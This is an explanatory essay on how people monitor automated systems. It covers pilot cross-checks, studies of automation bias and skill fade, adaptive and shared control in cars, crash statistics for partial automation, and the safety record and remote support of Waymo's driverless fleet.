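A navigation app could display how long ago somebody last observed a road. Displaying the time since the last download could mislead drivers. At 08:20 on Mill Lane, an app that had downloaded its data at 08:19 would have looked up to date but been wrong. Even the time since the last observation is weak evidence of a closure. If a road closes on average once every two years, the chance that it has closed in the 30 days since anyone checked is about 4% (1 − e^(−30/730)), so a warning about every month-old record would nearly always be a false alarm. "Last car passed 2 minutes ago" would be more useful, at least on a busy street.

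In a cockpit, a display could show the satellite position beside one from ground beacons or inertial sensors, with the distance between them. A blended position hides this difference. The crew, or an alarm, would still need a threshold for treating the gap as a problem. If the inertial estimate could drift by a mile an hour, for example, a 5-mile gap after six hours might be normal drift, but a 50-mile gap would be alarming. Spoofing that shifts the satellite position slowly could stay below the threshold for a long time. The comparison also fails if false satellite data has already corrupted the inertial position.

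The Turkish Airlines crew knew that an altimeter was faulty, but not that the autothrottle depended on it. A line on the display such as "Autothrottle height: −8 ft (left)", next to the right altimeter's reading of nearly 2,000 feet, would have shown them the connection. They would still have had to look at it while busy with the landing checklist.

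## What do training and crew procedures add?

A display can show that two altimeters disagree, but somebody has to be free to look at it. Airlines try to ensure that somebody is by giving two pilots defined jobs and training them to question the automation and each other. Most drivers of cars with partial automation have no trained partner and little instruction beyond the owner's manual.

### How two pilots share the monitoring

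At any moment, one pilot is the "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the "pilot monitoring", who checks the aircraft's path and handles most other tasks, such as the radio. The FAA's non-binding guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), makes the aircraft's path the highest priority for both pilots.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, shows what this means in an ordinary turn with the autopilot on:

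1. The pilot monitoring repeats the controller's instruction over the radio, and the two pilots confirm that they understood the same heading.
2. The pilot flying dials in the heading and selects the mode that will follow it.
3. Both pilots check the number, then the mode label, then whether the aircraft is actually turning.

Callouts require each pilot to respond to the other's observations. If the pilot monitoring says "One dot high", meaning slightly above the descent path, the pilot flying should say "correcting" and do so. Under a common rule, the pilot monitoring takes the controls if the pilot flying ignores two challenges in a row. Pilots should also announce when they stop monitoring, for instance to read a chart. The Air Canada first officer was looking down while the captain lined up with the taxiway at San Francisco, so nobody was checking the captain's interpretation of the lights.

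A cross-check should compare two independent sources, but it is easy to compare sources that aren't independent. In July 2013, an Airbus A320 crew took off with the wrong flap setting after the first officer re-entered the take-off data for a different runway. The captain had watched the typing, "thinking that I was verifying it at the same time", according to a report reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation. When the captain questioned the setting before take-off, the first officer glanced at the data, apparently for the wrong runway, and confirmed it. At Brisbane, too, the two pilots' calculations agreed because both had used the runway's normal length.

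Crews also try to keep other work away from moments when they would have little time to correct an error. The guide rates the phases of a flight by their vulnerability, which is high near the ground, during turns and in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, and low in steady cruise or on the ground with the parking brake set. Pilots should brief the approach before they start to descend, and refuse a last-minute runway change that they have not prepared for. Procedures can also add work at busy moments. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet, when new altitudes and radio frequencies were likely. The airline later dropped the rule.

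The guide says pilots should look at the instruments more often in vulnerable phases of flight, but gives no numbers. This advice fits the simple model of checking intervals, since an unnoticed deviation does more damage near the ground than in cruise.

### How good is the evidence for these procedures?

Finding a monitoring lapse before an accident is weak evidence that the lapse caused it, because lapses are also common on flights that end safely. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 airline flights and counted between 1 and 19 departures from monitoring procedures on each. The usual argument for better monitoring nevertheless starts from accidents. The NTSB found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of 37 major US airline accidents involving crew error between 1978 and 1990.

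Comparing crews is more informative. Observers on more than 15,000 ordinary flights rated how well the crew monitored and recorded the errors that the crew mishandled. The Flight Safety Foundation gives these results for ratings made before take-off:

| Monitoring | Share of crews | Mishandled errors per flight | Flights with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3% | 2.1 | 72% |
| Marginal | 17% | 1.3 | 57% |
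| Good | 69% | 0.7 | 38% |
| Outstanding | 11% | 0.7 | 39% |

Poor crews mishandled three times as many errors as crews with better than marginal ratings, but the guide wrongly says the same of marginal crews. Weighted by the number of crews in each group, poor and marginal crews together averaged about 1.4 mishandled errors, twice as many as the better-rated crews. Outstanding crews did no better than good ones.

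The guide acknowledges that fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The same observers also judged both the monitoring and the errors, and an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle an error may rate its monitoring lower.

The evidence for individual procedures is thinner. The guide draws on 188 reports of monitoring errors from pilots at one large US airline. About two-thirds of the errors happened during climb, descent, approach or landing, which take up perhaps a quarter of a three-hour flight. This supports keeping those phases clear of other work. The pilot monitoring eventually caught the problem in a third of the cases, and air traffic control in another third. We can't tell from these reports how many errors callouts normally catch, because pilots rarely report errors that a callout corrects at once.

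The guide's recommendations come from existing airline practice and its authors' expertise. A controlled trial would be difficult, since serious errors are rare and few airlines would agree to drop callouts for comparison. The procedures plausibly help and require few resources, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

### Does a second pilot catch the automation's errors?

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. A 2001 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues also found that a second crew member did not reduce these errors.

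The benefit of a second pilot can disappear. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot working alone misses one automation error in ten. Two pilots who watched just as carefully, and independently, would together miss only one in 100. But they share the same displays, expectations and early start. If each misses 5% of errors on four flights out of five, and 30% on the fifth because both are tired or the display is misleading, each still misses one in ten overall, but the crew misses one in 50. If having a partner also makes each pilot less careful, the rest of the benefit can disappear. Even if they worked independently, two pilots who each missed 32% of errors would together miss about one in ten (0.32²), about the same as one careful pilot alone.

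The experiments tested only one of the second pilot's roles. The second pilot can also take over if the first falls ill or falls asleep. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, which would let airlines operate long flights with fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea and published its conclusions in June 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently show that, with current cockpits, such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. Their concerns included workload, undetected errors, fatigue and what would happen if the lone pilot became incapacitated.

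In aviation, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove a safeguard, so the failure to demonstrate equal safety counts against single-pilot cruise even though it does not show that the practice is dangerous. The resting pilot is also a slow backup, because someone who has just woken up needs time to think clearly and then has to learn what has happened. When the captain of Air France 447 came back from a rest break, the aircraft was already falling, and he did not work out why in time.

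### Can training prevent automation bias?

Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, in which they miss an event that the automation also missed. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, while a missed event gives no prompt. Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion, in their 2010 review, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias is therefore too sweeping.

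People may also learn more from seeing the automation fail than from being told that it can. In the 2008 life-support experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some of the 24 participants were only told that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the readings afterwards, but not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 5 of the 24 followed it, too few to show whether the training had prevented such errors.

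Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger test with 88 engineering students and a similar task. After two practice sessions, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the experiment. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that served as the test. These are the numbers who followed it:

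| Correct diagnoses before the test | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, a single earlier failure cut the error rate by more than three-quarters, but a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 20 such experiments if the failure had no real effect. The benefit could also be limited to the first row, since the two groups differed by one student after 20 correct diagnoses. The protection may wear off, or the groups may be too small to show it.

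The students' checking is more encouraging. Over about two hours, those who had seen a failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept working correctly, but they continued to check. But two hours is short compared with the months a pilot or driver may go without a failure.

Training people to check does not ensure that they take in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it, but only 1 of those 5 could report the contradiction. Three remembered the normal nitrogen flow implied by the aid's diagnosis, although their screen had shown a much lower one. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there made a similar mistake.

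To keep their attention on the setting, both pilots point at the number when one of them sets a new altitude, and one says it aloud. Japanese railway workers do something similar with signals. In a 1994 laboratory test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people doing a simple task made about 2.4 errors per 100 actions normally and 0.4 when they pointed and spoke. That result may not carry over to a cockpit, which is much more complicated. A crew can also recite a number without thinking about it, just as Bainbridge noted that operators can write numbers in a log without thinking about them.

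Airlines can put failures into simulator sessions, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists suitable subtle failures in its monitoring guidance. The FAA recommends training with partial failures and faulty sensors but accepts that no programme can cover every malfunction. Nobody knows how often pilots need to see a failure, or how far the lesson carries over to a different kind of failure. On Volvo's test track, some drivers still hit the bag after an earlier lane drift.

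### Which flying skills fade?

A pilot who catches an error may then have to fly without the automation. The FAA warns that airline pilots' flying skills can decline because they usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested which skills suffer. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation.

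The pilots' manual flying and instrument scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental work that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

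The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over several years, so it can't show how quickly the skills decline. The association with mind-wandering may also run the other way, since pilots who find navigation difficult may be less inclined to follow along when a computer does it. The pattern still matters for practice, because a pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the steering guidance on the display is exercising the skill that lasts best while the computer works out where to go.

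Useful practice therefore has to remove the navigation aids as well. The FAA suggests a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out, without steering guidance, automatic thrust or help from controllers. It considers this a better test than the one-engine approach, which pilots can rehearse. It also recommends switching off different parts of the automation on ordinary flights. However, it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number.

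Manual flying also takes attention. In a 2013 incident described by the Flight Safety Foundation, a first officer chose to practice flying a large airliner by hand below 10,000 feet. The controller then changed the runway. While the captain was looking down to reprogram the computer and find the new chart, the aircraft descended below its assigned altitude. The hand flying had left the crew with less spare capacity to handle the runway change.

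Pilots can practise part of the mental work of flying with the autopilot on, by predicting what the aircraft will do next and checking whether it does. This takes no simulator time, and if the aircraft does something else, the pilot knows immediately that either the prediction or the automation was wrong.

### What do drivers learn from a briefing?

Car buyers usually get a manual and perhaps a few minutes with a salesperson. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested whether such information changes how people drive. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, 96 people drove an Infiniti Q50 that controlled its own speed and had one of two steering systems. According to Russell's slides, *Driver Expectations for Control Errors, Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, one system kept the car centred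 in its lane, while the other let it sway and often needed correction. Half of the drivers received a briefing on the system they drove, and half received a briefing on the one they didn't.

The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. In the seventh of 12 trials, either the car steered out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

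On public roads, drivers who had heard the more favourable briefing, which lasted a few minutes, were more likely to take their hands off the wheel whichever system they had, even when the car's behaviour contradicted what they had been told. Neither the briefing nor the quality of the steering affected how quickly they responded to the surprise, but with only about 24 drivers per briefing for each kind of surprise, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Some drivers in every group did not brake for the slow vehicle and left it to the cruise control.

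After the surprise, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, although their stated trust in the car did not change significantly. Every driver experienced a surprise, so the study can't fully separate its effect from that of time on the track. Still, attention normally declines during a drive, and here it improved. The students in Manzey's experiment also kept checking after their trust had recovered, so stated trust in a system may be a poor measure of whether a lesson has lasted.

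Written information seems to last less well. In a 2013 simulator study by Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, 51 people read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then drove with it three times over six weeks. Their understanding moved towards how the system behaved during their drives, and they tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. This is a serious problem for a warning about stopped cars, which a driver may not encounter for years.

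The manual also has to state the system's limits, and Ford's left out the limit on stationary vehicles. Drivers who have the right information may still not use it, as happened with the trained drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track. A briefing that exaggerates what a car can do is probably harmful, but an accurate briefing does not ensure that a driver will act in time.

### What a driver can't borrow from the cockpit

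Callouts, challenges and taking over the controls all need a second qualified person. A passenger can read out directions or point at a barrier, but has no brake pedal and no duty to watch the road. Drivers can announce that they are looking down at a screen, but in most cars nobody can take over the monitoring until they look up.

Repeated practice needs a schedule and somebody to enforce it. Airline pilots return to the simulator at least once a year, and an examiner can fail them. US airlines have had to include monitoring in that training since March 2019. The rule followed several accidents, including the 2009 Colgan Air crash in New York State, in which the crew did not notice that their aircraft had lost 50 knots in 22 seconds. Most drivers, by contrast, pass one driving test, often decades before they first use partial automation. They can also face an unfamiliar system after renting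 a car or after a software update to their own.

Some of the workload advice for pilots also applies to drivers. They can enter a destination while parked, just as flight crews set the parking brake before reprogramming the computer, and leave the screen alone near junctions and roadworks. But pilots know when the descent will begin, and in cruise they usually have time to recover from a deviation. A driver on an empty motorway may have only a few seconds between seeing a stopped car and reaching it, so it is not safe to catch up on other tasks on a quiet stretch of road.

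## Is it better to give the human more to do, or to stop relying on the human?

Training is meant to make people better at monitoring. Designers can also change the job, either by giving people more of the work, so there is less to monitor, or by building automation that is safe when nobody is watching. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls it problematic to turn active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

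### Handing a task back now and then

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the human and the automation while the system is running. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used much the same three tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment, with imperfect automation again monitoring the engine gauges. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions. After the first 40 minutes, one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes, then returned them to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over the gauges. The remaining participants never took them over.

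All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. People selected for doing badly tend to improve anyway, because some of them were just unlucky, but that can't explain the improvement in the first group, where everyone took a turn at manual control. The sessions ended 40 minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show whether manual control helped because people relearned how the gauges behave or because it broke up the routine, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's clock test.

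Selecting people by their performance would be difficult outside a laboratory. The experimenters knew which failures people had missed because they had programmed the failures. If a real system could detect the malfunctions it had missed, it would not need a person to find them.

Timing matters too. In a follow-up with 24 pilots, researchers gave some pilots the gauges back when the flying was easy and helped them with the tracking when it was hard. These pilots caught more failures than pilots without adaptive automation, and the benefit continued after the automation took the gauges back. Pilots who got the opposite timing did no better than those without adaptive automation.

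Switching between manual and automated control can be harmless for simple tasks. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 18 people alternate between 10 minutes of manual control and 10 minutes with one of three tasks automated. They found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed manual control. However, 10 minutes is too short for much skill to fade or for someone to lose track of a complicated situation.

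*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, treats these hand-overs as the main risk. It compares the early research with work from 2013 to 2023 and recommends that pilots be able to see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It also distinguishes adaptive automation, which switches by itself, from adaptable automation, which the pilot adjusts. Adjusting the automation adds to an overloaded pilot's work.

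*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and estimated that adaptive automation improved safety by 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.55. By that estimate, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. "Safety" covers measures such as awareness of the situation and responses to failures, since experiments rarely record accidents. Many of the studies also tested taking work away from busy people, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of giving work back.

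The benefits were strongest when the system switched in response to the person's state, such as a high workload, and weakest when it switched in response to poor performance. People may take a switch prompted by poor performance as a reprimand. Johnson also cites experiments in which people under stress were more confident and worked more actively when they could choose the level of automation themselves, which is a reason not to dismiss adaptable systems.

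Frequent hand-overs in a car have a drawback, because the driver's attention takes time to recover after each one. In Pipkorn's 2024 road study, recovery took more than 15 seconds after a request. If the car returned the steering every ten minutes, that would add up to at least a minute and a half of weakened attention per hour. The drivers in the study had believed the car was driving itself, so drivers who had been watching the road would probably recover sooner.

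### Steering together

In shared control, the driver and the car both act on the steering wheel all the time. A motor pushes the wheel towards the angle that the software has chosen, and the driver can feel the push and resist it. In a simple version, the twisting force that the driver needs to hold a different angle is:

force = stiffness × (driver's angle − car's angle)

Suppose the driver wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees from where the car wants it. With a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree, the driver has to apply 1 newton-metre, which is about the same as holding up half a kilogram at the rim. With a stiffness of 0.5, the driver has to hold up the equivalent of 2.7 kilograms. A stiffer system corrects an inattentive driver better, but it also makes an attentive driver push harder when the software is wrong.

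With shared control, the driver can feel a steering failure that would otherwise give no warning. If the car starts to follow the wrong lane marking, the wheel pulls sideways in the driver's hands. But the wheel feels normal if the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle and continues straight ahead. Shared control would therefore have done little to warn the driver in San Antonio, whose car was in its lane and needed to brake or change lanes.

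Drivers in the motorcycle experiment described earlier reacted sooner with shared control, although they were expecting failures. Some cars on sale have a mild form of shared control called cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without switching the system off. According to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, an IIHS study found that users of these systems were more likely to stay engaged than users of systems that switch off when the driver steers. The two groups may also differ in other ways, but drivers do have a reason not to correct a system that switches off every time they correct it.

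Constant help may encourage complacency. A 2015 simulator study by Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues compared continuous steering support with support that acted only when the car strayed too far from its path. Only the continuous support left drivers complacent.

### The car as the backup

The Petermeijer study points towards reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in only when needed. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 91 students in a desktop driving simulator. During each drive, which lasted less than three minutes, the students also did a memory task on a laptop beside the screen. A fallen tree blocked the way after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle did so after about two. At 70 km/h, the students had about 5 seconds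 to respond to the tree and 2 seconds to respond to the motorcycle.

Some students supervised automation that drove into both hazards unless they intervened. Others drove themselves while an eye tracker monitored them for distraction. If they looked away from the road for 3 seconds, the "eyes-only" backup took over, steered to the centre of the lane and gradually slowed down. The "context" backup took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Half of the students with a backup could see when it was active, and the other half believed they were driving an ordinary car.

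The researchers left two students out of the analysis. These are the results for the other 89:

| Arrangement | Students | Tree | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised automation, hands off | 13 | 10 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Supervised automation, one hand on the wheel | 13 | 2 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Eyes-only backup, visible | 13 | 4 crashed | 2 crashed |
| Eyes-only backup, hidden | 13 | 6 crashed | 0 crashed |
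| Context backup, visible | 12 | 11 crashed | 6 crashed |
| Context backup, hidden | 13 | 9 crashed | 7 crashed |
| Ordinary driving | 12 | 0 crashed | 0 crashed |

The backup kept students more involved than supervised automation did. The software classified students as distracted 75% of the time with supervised automation, 54% with a backup, and 53% in an ordinary car. Despite the similar distraction rates in the last two groups, students driving an ordinary car avoided every hazard, while those with a backup crashed in 45 of 102 encounters.

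Cabrall and colleagues attribute most of these crashes to problems with the simulation. In 18 cases the system malfunctioned, for instance by returning control to a distracted driver. In 19 others, students tried to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation. The researchers count only 3 crashes in which the student was not trying to avoid the hazard, and compare this rate of 3% with the 31% of encounters in which students supervising automation did not respond. The two figures are not really comparable, because the 31% comes from recorded steering and braking and the 3% from an experimenter's notes about students who crashed.

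The 19 crashes in which students could not get control back also point to a weakness in the design. Because of a programming error, the system treated drivers as attentive only after they had looked at the road for 4 seconds, instead of the intended 2. A distracted driver who looked up just as the tree appeared would have had about 1 second left after that wait. With the motorcycle, the driver would have had no time left even after the intended 2-second wait. A safer backup would hand over control as soon as the driver steered or braked firmly.

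The crashes also weaken the paper's conclusion that the context backup reduced unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe. The context backup was in control 17% of the time, against 56% for the eyes-only backup, and students who could see their backup preferred it. But students crashed in 33 of 50 encounters with the context version and 12 of 52 with the eyes-only version. The researchers judged safety by how often the car left the road and how safe students thought they had been, not by these crashes. If the simulator's malfunctions mostly affected the context version, they may explain its extra crashes.

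Holding the wheel did not help the drivers on Volvo's test track, but it helped students who were supervising the automation respond to the tree. The difference it made is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers acknowledge that confusion about which responses were allowed may have held students back. A student told to keep both hands off the wheel had more reason to hesitate than one already holding it.

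Hiding the backup made no clear difference to distraction or crashes in drives this short. The backup is hidden to stop drivers from relying on it over months, but owners would probably learn about it from the dealer, the manual or the first time it took over.

### Does supervised automation prevent crashes?

Automatic emergency braking is a much simpler backup than the one in Delft, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Asking people to supervise partial automation is justified only if the automation prevents crashes that such backups do not.

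In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS, Cicchino (2024) looked for this benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 US states. Among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW vehicles from 2013 to 2017, the study compared cars with partial automation to otherwise similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

Emergency braking, together with collision warnings, was associated with a 49% reduction in the Rogue's rear-end crashes on motorways. The table shows how crash rates changed with the addition of partial automation. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the 95% confidence intervals are in brackets:

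| Crashes | On motorways | On roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The second column suggests that something other than partial automation may explain the Rogue's promising result in the first. Drivers seldom use partial automation on slow local roads, where Nissan's system could steer only when the car was following another vehicle. If cars with partial automation crash less even where it is mostly off, something else about the cars or their owners probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one candidate, since the Rogue's advantage in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark.

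A weakness of this check is that Cicchino knew how many miles the cars had covered but not on which roads. If owners of Rogues with partial automation drove more on motorways and less on local roads than other Rogue owners, the figures would understate the benefit on motorways and show a false one on local roads. But to explain the whole ratio of 0.57, the share of their miles driven on slow roads would have to be only 57% of other Rogue owners' share, which would be a very large difference.

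The study also could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. In one trial, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If BMW owners used theirs for 15%, and the automation halved the risk of leaving the lane while it was on, the overall ratio would be about 0.93 (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5). If it doubled the risk, the ratio would be 1.15. The confidence interval for BMW includes both ratios, so the study cannot rule out that the automation halves or doubles the risk while it is on.

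Both systems were also early designs, but later evidence has not established a clear benefit either. A 2022 comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free system, found no meaningful difference in relevant crashes on motorways. IIHS president David Harkey described partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). He also said that insurance claims showed no reduction from assisted-driving systems, according to Claims Journal.

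The most favourable result comes from a 2023 field study of Cadillac drivers, in which hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise than with manual driving or adaptive cruise control alone in similar conditions. Smoother driving could prevent some crashes, but hard braking is an imperfect measure of risk because a car can crash without braking at all, as the Ford in San Antonio did when it hit the stopped Honda.

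Crash-avoidance features, meanwhile, continue to show safety benefits. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 in which the benefits grew as carmakers combined and improved features. Emergency braking alone reduced the rate of property-damage claims by 13%, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

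Partial automation can add only a little to this. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would have prevented some of those anyway.

### Why manufacturers' figures look better

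Manufacturers have data that IIHS lacks, because their cars can record when the automation was on. But a company can still make an unfair comparison. In 2021, US interstates carried 26% of miles driven and had 10% of crashes. The crash rate on interstates was therefore about 38% of the average for all roads:

10% of crashes ÷ 26% of miles = 0.38

A system that has no effect on safety would appear to prevent 62% of crashes if drivers used it only on interstates and we compared its crash rate with the average for all roads.

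Tesla's published figures compared crash rates with Autopilot on and off. Noah Goodall adjusted them in 2024 for the amount of motorway driving and found that the two rates were closer than Tesla had reported. Other differences are harder to adjust for. Drivers may switch the automation off in heavy rain or before a difficult bend, so the manual miles include more of the dangerous ones. If the automation fails and the driver takes over just before an impact, the crash can also be counted as manual, unless the company counts crashes shortly after the system switches off as automation crashes.

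A fair comparison would match the road, weather, traffic, driver and type of car, and count the same kinds of crashes in the same way. To make this comparison, outside researchers would need the manufacturers' records of when the automation was on.

### Letting the driver look away

Conditional automation lets drivers stop watching the road, so the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and prompt them to take over. If it misses a stopped vehicle, the driver may not be looking.

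It also has to allow for a slow return. A driver who has been reading is in much the same position as a resting pilot whom a lone colleague calls back to the controls. Pipkorn's drivers needed at least 15 seconds, in which a car travels 250 metres at 60 km/h and about 460 metres at 110 km/h. Mercedes-Benz chose the easier, low-speed case for Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and at first worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h.

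If the driver does not respond, the car needs a way to stop safely. As it gets better at this, it relies less on the driver and comes closer to Level 4.

### Cars without a driver

Waymo runs the best-studied fleet of driverless taxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

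Waymo must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers might settle between themselves, so the researchers decided which crashes to count by reading a description of each incident and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that only 22% of the incidents involving automated vehicles definitely or possibly met that standard. A different standard would change the exact percentage, and the method will become unworkable as the number of incidents grows. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that a federal order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

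The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk or tired drivers. This is the right comparison for judging whether a typical car journey becomes safer, but it does not show that a Waymo is 68% safer than a sober, attentive driver. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Harkey says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

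Waymo's own figure is higher, at 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Fortune reported it in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, and it covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The 82% and 68% figures are for different kinds of crashes, so both could be correct.

The mileage is still too small to say much about deaths. The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA figures in Axios. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, and a fleet with that rate would have about a 5% chance of none (e^−2.97). The rate in Waymo's cities may also differ from the national one.

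### The freeway closure

Several driverless Waymos entered a construction closure on a California freeway in 2026, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets as of 18 November. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

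The closure would add nothing to Waymo's injury figures because nobody crashed, but it was still dangerous, since road workers may be standing in a closed lane. A low crash rate is good evidence of safety in situations a fleet meets often, but weaker evidence of safety in rare ones where a mistake has so far been harmless.

Temporary closures are also harder for a driverless car than for a navigation app, because the app can rely on the driver to notice the barrier. The car's software must recognise cones, signs and parked police cars as evidence that the road is closed, even when the map shows it as open.

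Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same barrier. Human drivers enter closed roads too, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. However, if the company learns of the first car's error quickly, it can send every other car another way, which nobody can do with thousands of separate drivers.

### Work that moves to remote staff

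Removing the driver ends the vigilance problem inside the car, but some of the work moves to remote staff. When a Waymo cannot interpret a scene, it can send them a request for information or advice while it continues to control the steering and brakes. The request alerts staff to the problem, so they do not need to watch a screen for hours in case a car makes a mistake.

As with an alarm, this works only if the car detects the problem. A car that wrongly classifies a closed lane as open will not request help. A person monitoring the cameras of many reliable cars for such errors would have a worse vigilance problem than a driver watching one car. Like Bainbridge's plant operators responding to an alarm, the remote worker also starts without knowing what happened before the call. The worker sees the scene only through the car's cameras.

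The number of staff needed to answer cars' requests for help depends on how many requests arrive at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every four hours and that each request takes a minute. On average, about four people are busy, so a staff of ten would usually be enough. But if a closed freeway and the resulting detours make 300 cars ask at almost the same time, ten people need half an hour to answer them all. Cars at the end of that queue need a safe place to wait, and there may not be one on a freeway.
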